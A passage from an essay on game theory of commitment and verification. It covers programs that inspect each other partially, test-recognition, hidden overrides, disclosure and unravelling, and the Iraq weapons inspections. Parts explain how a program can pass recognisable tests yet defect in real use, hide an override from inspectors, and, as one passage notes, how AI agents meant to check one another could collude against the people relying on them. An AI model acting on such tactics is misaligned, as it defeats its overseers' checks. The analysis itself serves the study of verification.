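If the agent recognises one simulation in ten, Alice has to simulate about 93% of the time instead of 83%. The agent defects 7.8% of the time, and she earns about $15,300, slightly less than before. If it recognises more than one simulation in six, theft is more profitable than honesty even when she simulates every time, so no equilibrium with trust remains, however low the fee. The same limit applies if the agent never recognises a simulation but Bobble can swap the code afterwards, with z as the chance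 that the swap succeeds.

The limit of one in six is Bobble's profit from honesty divided by the amount it can steal. If Alice entrusted the agent with enough money for Bobble to steal $1.5 million, and its honest profit stayed at $25,000, the limit would fall to one in 60, and she would walk away from an agent that recognised simulations that often.

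## Programs that see each other only in part

Alice could either learn exactly what Bobble's agent would do or learn nothing, and the agent never examined her. Two programs that meet may instead each have a little information about the other, such as which company made it or how it behaved in some tests. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) extend Tennenholtz's program game to such cases in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

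In their model, each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. A belief is a list of the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A fixed rule, the transparency map, determines which belief each program produces in its opponent. Under full transparency, the opponent is certain which program it faces. Under no transparency, all programs produce the same belief.

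A program also needs a rule for acting on a belief. In the main version, it works out whether it would cooperate with each possible opponent if it were certain of facing that one. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, its caution level.

For example, suppose programs see only which company made their opponent. Company A sells ten programs, nine that cooperate with cooperators and one that always defects, and the map gives each of the ten a probability of 10%. A cooperator with a caution level of 0.8 will cooperate with any program made by company A, because the chance that the program cooperates with cooperators is 90%. At a caution level of 0.95, it will defect against all ten.

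The model doesn't require these beliefs to be accurate. If every player chose the one program that always defects, their opponents' programs would still receive the same 90%. But the players can foresee this and submit more suspicious programs.

### Programs that look alike

In one example of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. A player who submits one of company A's cooperating programs may get 2. If she submits the defecting program instead, her opponent's program receives the same belief and still cooperates, so she gets 3.

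Duclaux and his co-authors call this an undetectable deviation. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program she might submit and any belief it might receive, she can switch to a program that looks the same to her opponent but plays whatever action she chooses. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises, have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game without code reading.

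Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but one player's action is not a best reply to the other's. She can switch to a lookalike that plays a best reply. The other program receives the same belief and acts as before, so she gains, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. The two actions must therefore be best replies to each other, which makes them an equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, the players can reproduce any pure equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that ignore their beliefs and always take the equilibrium actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium outcome.

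An inspection can therefore reveal many facts about a program and still not help. For example, knowing a program's maker, size and programming language is useless if a cooperator and a defector can share all three. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the principle in employment economics that an extra signal can improve a contract only if it adds information about what the worker did.

Lookalikes become scarcer as inspection improves. For every program to have a lookalike that acts differently, each group of indistinguishable programs must contain at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, there can then be at most four groups. If an inspection sorts the programs into five groups, at least one program has no such lookalike. That makes cooperation possible in principle but doesn't guarantee it.

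If the test inputs are fixed and known, a program can pass as a cooperator by cooperating on all of them, and still defect on every other input. As Duclaux and colleagues put it, testing can deter opportunism only if a program can't distinguish test inputs from the inputs it will really face.

If it can't distinguish them, a single test may be enough. Suppose that the opponent secretly draws one test at random from the same inputs as the real encounter, and cooperates only if the program cooperates on the test. A program that defects on a share f of inputs passes with probability 1 − f and then earns 2 + f on average. If it fails, the opponent defects and it earns −(1 − f) on average. Its overall average is

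(1 − f)(2 + f) − f(1 − f) = 2(1 − f).

This is below 2 for any f above zero, so always cooperating is best. (This calculation is not from the paper.) With these payoffs, a single test that the program can't recognise is enough to make always cooperating its best choice, which even a thousand recognisable tests would not do.

### A retaliation clause that nobody reads

The theorem also applies to threats, although this application is not from the paper. Suppose a defender's program contains a clause that runs only after an attack and that inspection never covers. A program whose clause retaliates then looks the same as one whose clause does nothing. Suppose also that the defender's program learns nothing about the challenger's, so both players have undetectable deviations. The payoffs, listed with the challenger's first, are those of the earlier threat example without the installation cost.

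| | Clause retaliates | Clause does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger holds back | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Challenger attacks | −6, −3 | 4, 0 |

By the theorem, inspecting the rest of the code adds no pure-equilibrium outcomes to the two that exist without inspection. Either the challenger attacks and the clause does nothing, or he holds back and the clause is real. In the second case, the defender has no reason to fake the clause, because it never runs. The theorem therefore still allows deterrence, but only the kind that depends on the threat never being tested.

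Deterrence is fragile when the challenger cannot see whether the defender's retaliation clause is real or empty. Suppose a challenger who means to hold back still attacks by accident 2% of the time. A defender with a real clause then earns an average of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 3 = 9.74, and one with an empty clause earns 9.80. Since nobody can see the difference, even this small gain is enough for her to leave the clause empty. The challenger can work this out, so he attacks and earns 4.

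If the inspection covered the clause, the challenger's program could attack only defenders whose clause was empty. Emptying the clause would then lower the defender's payoff from 9.74 to 0, so she would keep it real. Being able to read the clause would leave the challenger worse off, because he could no longer gain 4 by attacking and his accidental attacks would lose him 0.12 on average.

### Eight programs with a blurred view

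Some forms of partial inspection rule out lookalikes. Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria of the same prisoner's dilemma for eight programs to see how much transparency is needed for cooperation.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot |
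| OBot | If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| DupocBot | If it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it |
| CupodBot | Unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect against it |

The last two, DupocBot and CupodBot, are proof-searching programs from Critch and colleagues, who left open what happens when the two play each other. Duclaux and his co-authors settled this with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program gives the other, so the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because a valid proof can't establish something false. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, however long they search.

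In one version of the experiment, a program's belief about its opponent gives more weight to programs that act as the opponent does against most of the eight. In the other, it gives more weight to programs whose source code is similar to the opponent's. The transparency level, from 0 to 1, is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. At 0.5, about as much uncertainty remains as if there were three equally likely programs.

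A level of about 0.35 in the behavioural version corresponds to halving a program's weight for each difference in behaviour. A program facing DupocBot then gives DupocBot a probability of 50%, and TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot 12.5% each. The other four share the remaining 12.5%. DupocBot would cooperate with itself, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, which together have 64%. Two copies of DupocBot therefore cooperate at a caution level of 0.6 but defect at 0.7. (These figures, and those for TitForTatBot below, are calculated from the published table of outcomes.)

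Duclaux and colleagues raised the transparency level in steps of 0.01. They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. The next table shows the lowest level at which some equilibrium is fully cooperative.

| Caution level | Behavioural signal | Source-code signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
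| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With the behavioural signal and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 there is a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium. At a caution level of 1, only full transparency is enough for cooperation, because otherwise the belief about the opponent's program leaves some weight on every program.

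The jump at 0.48 comes from a small change in what DupocBot does. Two copies of TitForTatBot already cooperate with each other at 0.47. But when DupocBot faces TitForTatBot at 0.47, it assigns only 79.9% probability to its opponent being a program it would cooperate with, so it defects. TitForTatBot assigns 93% when it faces DupocBot, so it cooperates. A player can therefore earn 3 instead of 2 by switching from TitForTatBot to DupocBot. At 0.48, DupocBot's figure rises to 80.5%, so it cooperates and the switch gains nothing. DupocBot would also cooperate at 0.47 if it could identify TitForTatBot with certainty, so its uncertainty creates the incentive to switch that breaks up the cooperation.

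Even in this experiment, more transparency doesn't always bring more cooperation. With the behavioural signal and a caution level of 0.8, populations at transparency levels between 0.13 and 0.15 never settled but cycled among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot. Both programs cooperated in about 20% of encounters on average. Cooperation disappeared just above 0.15 and didn't return until 0.48. Similar windows occurred at 0.03 for a caution level of 0.7, and from 0.34 to 0.37 for a caution level of 0.9.

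The single thresholds above also depend on the assumption that DupocBot can't find a proof that DBot or EBot will cooperate. Whether it can depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. If it can, cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in some ranges of low transparency and disappears again before the upper range begins. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether the set of equilibria changes steadily with transparency in general.

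The thresholds also apply only to these eight programs and their caution rule. At every transparency level above zero, each of the eight produces a different belief, so a program given the transparency map could identify its opponent from the belief alone. None of the eight does this. Cooperation therefore fails at low levels because of how the programs use the information, and better-designed programs might need much less of it to cooperate.

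The designer of such a system may want the level to be low. Duclaux and colleagues have in mind AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work. If those agents cooperated, they would be colluding against the people who rely on the checks.

### Seeing only how similar the other program is

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each program sees only one number, which measures how much the two programs differ. In the paper's simplest example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the number it sees is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

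If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and both programs always cooperate. If one player lowers hers to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so her program cooperates when the noise is at most 0.8, and her opponent's when it is at most 0.9. She gains 0.2 by defecting 20% of the time but loses 0.3 because her opponent defects 10% of the time. Lowering her threshold therefore doesn't benefit her, since it also makes her program less similar to her opponent's.

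More noise doesn't hurt cooperation here as long as the noise has an upper limit. If the noise doubles, the players can double their thresholds and get the same result. If the noise has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, full cooperation is impossible in equilibrium.

The score can also be much cruder. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a signal reading only "similar" or "different" can support any outcome that gives each player at least the floor in Tennenholtz's theorem, if the measure of similarity suits that outcome. Noise can benefit the player whose view is worse. Suppose that both programs cooperate when the signal reads "similar", but one wrongly receives "different" 5% of the time and defects. Its owner averages 3.05 and the other player 2.85. The other player accepts this because any change to her program would make the signal read "different".

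A perfect lookalike would undermine cooperation, but the basic model rules it out because the score depends on how the programs make their decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider players who try to force the reading to zero and sometimes succeed. In the example with thresholds of 1, a program that always defects and passes for a copy with probability s earns 4s + (1 − s) = 1 + 3s on average. This is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as s is below two thirds, so cooperation can survive even if the disguise works more than half the time.

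A visible label that has no connection with behaviour offers no such protection. If players can attach any label to any program, every equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Labels can still matter for a time in an evolving population. In simulations that Oesterheld and colleagues review, a group with one label happens to be cooperative and grows, until a Viceroy, a defector with the same label, appears and takes over. Meanwhile, another label may have become a sign of cooperation, and cooperation survives only by moving to new labels in this way.

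A related idea in biology is the green beard effect, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible trait and makes them help others who have the trait. It works only if individuals without the gene can't develop the trait.

The opposite problem is that two programs can behave identically but be written differently, which makes Tennenholtz's exact-copy check fragile. The simulation-based programs that Cooper and colleagues study avoid this problem because they respond only to what the other program does.

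Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate based on how similar they are. They used a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation is worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. When two networks started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other, nearly all of the 26 runs ended in mutual defection or something slightly worse. When the researchers trained each network before this process to do well against both copies of itself and random networks, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all the runs was about −2.77.

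The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but partly unlearned how to cooperate in the second. The researchers warn that learning to tell a copy from a random network may not prepare a network to recognise a trained, uncooperative opponent. A deliberate imitator would be such an opponent.

### Recognising intentions some of the time

Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, start from people rather than programs, and from the involuntary signs that Frank described, such as a poker player's face giving away a bluff. In their model, each player commits to a code of conduct that specifies how everyone should respond to what they notice about each other. Each then receives a signal about whether the other chose the same code.

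In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator 0. The code is to cooperate if the signal reads "same" and defect if it reads "different". Let q be the chance of recognising a player with a different code, and p the chance of a false alarm about one with the same code. Two players who follow the code each earn 5 − 4p on average. A player who always defects earns 6 if she isn't recognised and 1 if she is, or 6 − 5q on average. Following the code is at least as good if

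q ≥ 1/5 + 4p/5.

If there are no false alarms, recognising 20% of defectors is enough to keep defection from being worthwhile. The figure rises to 28% if a tenth of honest players set off a false alarm, and to 60% if half do.

False alarms do much less damage in Block and Levine's game than in Bagwell's, because its players have committed to acting on unfavourable signals, whereas Bagwell's follower could dismiss them as mistakes. A player who wanted to ignore bad signals would need a different code, which the other player might also recognise.

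If the same two players meet repeatedly, an even smaller chance of recognising a cheat is enough to deter cheating. Suppose there are two rounds and no false alarms. Players who receive a good signal cooperate in the first round and then copy each other's previous move, while players who receive a bad signal defect in both rounds. The best way to cheat is to cooperate first and defect in the last round. This earns 5 + 6 = 11 if the cheat goes unrecognised and 0 + 1 = 1 if the cheat is recognised, compared with 10 for following the code. Cheating is unprofitable if q is at least 10%, half the figure for a single round.

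With T rounds, and a code that answers any defection by defecting for good, the minimum is

q = 1/(4T + 2),

which is 2.4% for ten rounds and 0.25% for a hundred. A cheat who waits until the last round gains only 1, but one who is recognised at the start loses the benefits of cooperation in every round.

In these examples, a player with a different code is equally likely to be recognized however well she disguises it. A better disguise would bring q closer to p, and if the two were equal, the condition for cooperation would fail at any false-alarm rate below 100%. Block and Levine extend their result to a broad class of repeated games in which players see only noisy signals of each other's moves. In those games, detection can be arbitrarily weak, but every deviation from the code must raise the chance of a bad signal by at least some fixed amount, so a single undetectable deviation would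 violate the requirement.

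## Choosing which evidence of a commitment to show

In the program games above, a fixed rule determined what each player learned about the other, but often the inspected party chooses what to reveal. A defender can open one arsenal to visitors and keep another shut, or publish only some of her code. The simplest case is verifiable disclosure, where she can withhold evidence but can't forge it. She can't always hide a weakness by saying nothing, because a rival can draw conclusions from her silence.

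### How silence gives weakness away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with boxes of apples. Each box holds up to 100, and only the seller knows how many are inside. He can leave the box unlabelled or write something vague on it, but he can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the label, the seller does best to state the exact number.

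Economists call this argument unravelling. It implies that a law requiring sellers to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying, as long as disclosing and checking are free. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to report. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

The argument carries over to threats. Suppose defenders would retaliate with different strengths, spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can prove her own. The more strongly a rival expects a defender to retaliate, the less he dares to take from her. If nobody showed proof, he would assume every defender had the average strength of 50, so those above 50 would show proof. The remaining defenders would then average 25, so those above 25 would show proof too, and so on down to 0.

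This works only if the rival responds to small differences. Suppose he can only attack or hold back, and he attacks anyone he rates below 40. If everyone keeps quiet, he rates them all at 50 and holds back. The strong then gain nothing by showing their proof, and the weak are safe among them. This arrangement is fragile, because if those above 40 showed their proof for any reason, the silent ones would average 20 and he would attack them.

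The rival must also be able to check the claim. Grossman's example of a claim that can't be checked is a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, and a rival can't check a defender's boast about her temper either. When quality is too hard to verify, Grossman's seller offers a warranty that pays out if the product breaks down, since anyone can see a breakdown. A defender could similarly post a bond that she forfeits if she leaves an attack unanswered, much like the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example.

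### When some defenders have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to publish information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. If unravelling were complete, they would publish it. Dye answered that investors can't be sure a silent manager has any information. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this answer further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

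In the retaliation example, suppose that a share p of defenders, spread evenly over all strengths, have no way to prove their strength, and that the rival can't tell who they are. Let c be the strength he attributes to a silent defender. A defender with proof shows it if her strength is above c and otherwise keeps quiet. The silent group therefore consists of

- defenders without proof, who make up a share p of the population and average 50
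- defenders with proof but a strength below c, who make up a share (1 − p) × c/100 and average c/2.

The rival's estimate is right only if c is the average of the whole group:

c = [50p + (1 − p) × (c/100) × (c/2)] / [p + (1 − p) × c/100].

This simplifies to c² = p(100 − c)², and taking square roots gives

c = 100√p / (1 + √p).

If a quarter of defenders have no proof, the cut-off is 33. Out of 1,000 defenders, 250 can't prove anything and average 50. Another 250 could prove a strength below 33 but don't, and they average 17. The 500 silent defenders therefore average 33, which is what the rival assumes.

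Here, a weak defender bluffs by staying silent. She makes no false claim, but the rival thinks she may be strong and unable to prove it.

| Defenders without proof | Cut-off | Silent defenders | Silent although they have proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 9% |
| 4% | 17 | 20% | 16% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% | 25% |
| 64% | 44 | 80% | 16% |
| 100% | 50 | 100% | 0% |

A very small share of defenders without proof is enough to protect many weak ones, who withhold their own proof and pass as having none. When 1% of defenders have no proof, another 9% bluff in this way. If p is the share without proof, the share who bluff is √p − p, which is largest when p is 25%. As proof goes from rare to common, bluffing therefore increases at first, because more defenders have something to withhold. It falls only after three quarters of defenders have proof, when showing none is suspicious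 enough that most defenders with proof reveal it.

Outside news can expose this kind of bluff. Jung and Kwon point out that if investors learn bad news on their own, and managers respond with information showing that things aren't as bad as feared, the managers must have been withholding that information. If p is 25% and the rival learns from a spy that a silent defender's strength is at most 50, the cut-off falls from 33 to 17. A defender who can prove a strength of 25 now does so, and the rival learns that she had been hiding it.

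### Who gains when disclosure is a choice

The next table compares this outcome with two others, again with p at 25%. In one, nobody can disclose anything, and in the other, an authority requires everyone who has proof to show it. The last three columns give the rival's average estimate of each group's strength.

| Defenders | Share | True average | No disclosure | By choice | Compelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
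| Without proof | 25% | 50 | 50 | 33 | 50 |
| With proof, below 33 | 25% | 17 | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| With proof, above 33 | 50% | 67 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| All | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The rival is most accurate when disclosure is compulsory, with a root-mean-square error of 14 points, compared with 19 when defenders choose what to disclose and 29 when nothing is disclosed.

Defenders as a group do equally well in all three cases, because the estimates of a rival who understands the situation are right on average. If each extra point in his estimate is worth the same to a defender, leaving her the choice only moves benefits from some defenders to others. Compared with compulsion, strong defenders who can't prove their strength lose 17 points, and the weak ones who pass for them gain 17. But compulsion requires an authority that can tell who has proof, because otherwise weak defenders will say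 they have none.

Being able to choose which evidence to show can also harm the people who have that choice, if it affects what they build. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) study an agent who picks a project in secret and may later receive evidence of how it turned out. In their example, restated here for a defender, she chooses between two retaliation systems. One always has a strength of 4, and the other has a strength of 0 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 3. The defender cares how strong the rival thinks she is, and she has a 25% chance of obtaining proof of her system's strength.

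If the rival expects her to build the reliable system, he takes silence to mean 4. She can then secretly build the erratic one, show the proof if it turns out to be 6, and otherwise keep quiet. That gives her an average of 4.25, so she does it. The rival can foresee this, so she ends up with an average of 3. Partial transparency is therefore worse for her than evidence always coming out or never coming out, since in either of those cases she would have no reason to prefer the erratic system and could get 4.

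Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that such an agent gets at least half of what the best project would have given her, provided that no outcome is negative and she has some chance of obtaining evidence. If only an opponent who wants her to look bad can publish the evidence, she takes too little risk rather than too much, and if she also cares only about appearances, she may lose nearly all of the best project's value. If she and the opponent are equally likely to obtain the evidence, she chooses the best project.

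### A real module beside a hidden override

In these models, showing a piece of evidence settles whether a commitment is real, but authentic evidence about a program can leave that open. Suppose a defender shows her rival the module that launches retaliation. The module is installed and works when another part of the program calls it, but an override the rival hasn't seen cancels the call whenever retaliating would leave the defender worse off.

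An excerpt shows only that a program contains certain code. To prove a commitment, a player must also show that nothing in the rest of the program would change the result.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The program contains a routine that retaliates when called | The routine and any code it relies on |
| The program retaliated in at least one test | One authentic test record |
| The routine runs after every attack | All the code that can affect what runs after an attack |
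| Nothing can cancel it | The whole program, and anything able to alter it |
| The program has never failed a test | Every test record, and proof that there are no others |

A designer can reduce how much code a rival has to read. If one short routine receives every report of an attack, and no other part of the program can alter that routine or block its output, the rival may need to read only that routine. But the rival still has to confirm that the routine is isolated, which is a claim about the whole program.

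However, a single excerpt can expose a fake, so it matters who chooses it. Suppose the program has 50 modules and one contains the override. If the defender chooses which modules to show, she can show the other 49, and the override is an undetectable deviation. If the rival picks just ten at random, he has a 20% chance of finding it.

Unravelling may still help a rival who knows there are 50 modules, since he can treat a refusal to show the last one as a confession. If he doesn't know the number, he can't tell whether anything is missing. Milgrom acknowledged that his result depends on the buyer being able to tell. In effect, his buyer can verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know", as well as facts about the product. Iraq later had difficulty proving such a statement when it declared that it had no banned weapons left.

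Milgrom also considered a buyer who knows how many facts there are but has time to hear only a few. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This is a sensible way to read test records. Three genuine records of retaliation are strong evidence if the program's owner ran only three tests, but very weak evidence if she ran 100. A program that retaliates in only 10% of its tests would produce three such records in three tests only once in 1,000 times, but would almost certainly produce at least three in 100 tests.

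Choosing whether to show the override resembles a problem in finance that Gao and Lu (2024) analyse. An investor may find initial evidence about a firm, and sometimes also additional evidence that helps to interpret it. The investor trades the firm's shares, discloses some or all of the findings and then closes the position. Gao and Lu find that the investor always discloses the initial evidence but discloses the additional evidence strategically. In the program, the module corresponds to the initial evidence, and the override corresponds to the additional evidence because it changes what the module means.

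The defender may also design the test. In *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, Shishkin (2022) studies a sender whose test produces evidence only some of the time, and who can pretend that it produced none. When evidence is seldom produced, she chooses a test that reveals only whether quality is above a threshold. A defender in her position would offer a certificate showing that her program passed, but not its score.

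A committed defender may have trade secrets or weaknesses to protect, so withholding code is not always a sign of bluffing. Suppose 80 out of 100 defenders have no override, but 20 of these need to keep one module private, while the other 20 defenders have an override and hide it. The rival then sees 40 defenders who withhold a module, half of whom are committed. As in Dye's model, because some withhold for innocent reasons, the rival cannot be sure that any one of them is hiding something incriminating.

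### When the rival can use what he learns

A defender usually wants her rival to know how hard she would hit back. She may not want him to know how much she would put up with first, because he could demand exactly that much. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) study games of this kind in *From Design to Disclosure*. In their main application, a buyer can prove what a product is worth to her before a monopolist sets the price. If she proves the exact value, he sets the price at that value.

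When their pricing game is translated into threats, the defender concedes any demand up to her limit and fights over anything larger. Suppose limits are spread evenly from $0 to $100. The figures below, calculated for this example, show each side's average gain compared with a fight.

| What defenders disclose | Demand | Fights | Defender gains | Rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | 50% | $12.50 | $25.00 |
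| Only whether the limit is below $50 | $25 or $50 | 25% | $15.63 | $31.25 |
| The exact limit | The limit | 0% | $0 | $50.00 |

Forcing defenders to disclose everything ends the fights, but the rival gets all of the benefit. The partial disclosure in the second row is better for both sides than none, and defenders will choose it under the right expectations. Defenders with limits below $50 prove only that their limit is below $50, because the rival responds to any narrower claim by demanding the highest amount consistent with it. But the last row is also an equilibrium, because a defender gains nothing by staying silent if the rival treats silence as a sign of a $100 limit.

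Ali and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any pair of average payoffs that some way of releasing the sender's information could produce. Having the option to disclose can therefore make the sender better or worse off, depending on which equilibrium the two sides reach.

### Disclosing only to those who disclose

A defender might be unable to prove her strength without revealing something her rival could exploit, like Bob's password in the simulation example. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, propose a device that discloses a player's private information only if the other player has committed to using it in an agreed way and to disclosing their own.

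In their example, country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assessed its strength would learn which. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the territory is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and a strong country 2 wins 70% of wars while a weak one wins 30%. War is then worth 60 to a strong country 2 and 20 to a weak one. If there is only a one-in-five chance that country 2 is strong, country 1 does best to offer 20, which a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one refuses, leading to war.

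A strong country could avoid the war by admitting inspectors. Country 1 would then offer 60, but it would also know where to strike. Suppose country 1 gains 5 and country 2 loses 15 if a sneak attack hits the weak point, and country 1 loses 10 if it attacks the wrong place. Country 1 wouldn't risk a guess, but it would attack if it knew the location. The strong country would end up with 45 instead of 60, so it refuses inspection.

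The device lets country 2 admit inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to offer 65 to a strong country and not to use what it learns about the weak point. A weak country can't claim the 65, because the inspection would reveal that it is weak.

| Disclosure | Wars | Strong country 2 | Weak country 2 | Country 1 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or by unconditional choice | 20% | 60 | 20 | 68 | 96 |
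| Compelled | 0% | 45 | 5 | 77 | 90 |
| Conditional | 0% | 65 | 20 | 71 | 100 |

Compelled disclosure prevents every war here but leaves the two countries with less in total than secrecy does, because the sneak attacks destroy more than the wars would have. Conditional disclosure prevents both the wars and the sneak attacks. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, notes that conditional disclosure would be unnecessary if country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, because ordinary unravelling would then be enough.

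The main theorem shows that such devices can support exactly those outcomes that meet two conditions. First, the outcome must be feasible, meaning that some joint plan produces it, possibly with the help of a shared random signal. Second, each player, whatever their private information, must expect at least as much as they could get, without knowing the others' private information, if the others punished them as harshly as possible. The devices can therefore always support an efficient outcome that gives everyone this minimum, but they can also support very lopsided outcomes, so the players still have to agree on which to aim for.

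The proof uses an exact-copy check like Tennenholtz's, but the devices also control disclosure. Matching devices disclose their owners' information to one another. If one player submits a different device, the other players' devices withhold their information from that player and share it among themselves to carry out the punishment. They must withhold it because a player who knew the punishers' secrets might be able to escape the punishment or exploit the punishers. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that earlier devices, proposed by Peters and Szentes, disclose unconditionally. Punishers therefore lack this protection, so those devices support fewer outcomes.

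Checking for an exact copy is fragile, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that checks what the other programs would do. If each program always had to check first whether the other would disclose, neither would finish. Theirs therefore discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, so that the checking ends. An opponent can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it when ε is 1%. The programs also get no information about how deep in a chain of simulations they are, so they can't cheat only in the real game.

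A rival who reads a program's code to check its commitments may also find its owner's secrets there. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a modular design, which lets an agent reveal the code for its strategy and keep its private information separate. But a dishonest agent could hide an override in the part it keeps private. Their other suggestion avoids this problem by having each agent place a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code. The copies report only the devices' decisions, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything that another agent's device withheld. The copies can then confirm that there is no override without revealing a weak point. Each agent would still have to prove that the code in the box is the code that controls its behaviour outside.

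## Iraq's weapons and the inspections of 1991 to 2003

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required it to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its long-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. Economic sanctions would stay until Iraq proved it had done so. The inspectors could visit sites, take samples, read documents and question scientists. They could find weapons this way but couldn't prove that none were left, whereas Milgrom's buyer could check whether the salesman had reported everything he knew.

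### Destroyed without witnesses

In the summer of 1991, Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, ordered the destruction of his remaining weapons without telling the inspectors. According to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, his government didn't keep the documents that could have proved it. The inspectors therefore had to estimate what should be left by subtracting what Iraq had used or destroyed from what it had made, and they couldn't tell a gap in the paperwork from a hidden stockpile.

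Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspectors, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had declared using up 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. The other 6,500 could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The following month, Blix warned against concluding that this agent existed, but said he couldn't rule it out.

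Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. The next month, Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages and maintained that it had no banned weapons. Blix found that most of the declaration reprinted earlier documents and that it contained no new evidence to settle the open questions. By mid-February his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites. They found some empty chemical warheads and a missile that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpile.

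Suppose an inspector is 90% sure that a country has a hidden stockpile, and that one round of searches would find an existing stockpile half the time. If the first round finds nothing, the inspector should be 82% sure, and after four such rounds, 36% sure. This assumes that each round has an independent 50% chance of finding an existing stockpile. If the stockpile might be somewhere nobody thinks of looking, further rounds add little reassurance.

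The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, found no stockpiles. Its head, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had given up its weapons in 1991 and had no active programs when it was invaded, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004). But the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the war, notes that even after more than a year of searching an occupied country, Duelfer allowed for a small possibility that some weapons remained.

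### Doubt as a deterrent

One explanation for Iraq's behaviour is that Saddam was bluffing Iran, his main enemy in the region, which he had fought from 1980 to 1988. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of its 2004 final report, the Iraq Survey Group judged that he believed chemical weapons had stopped Iran's ground offensives in that war. If Iran thought he might still have chemical weapons, he could get some of their protection without having them.

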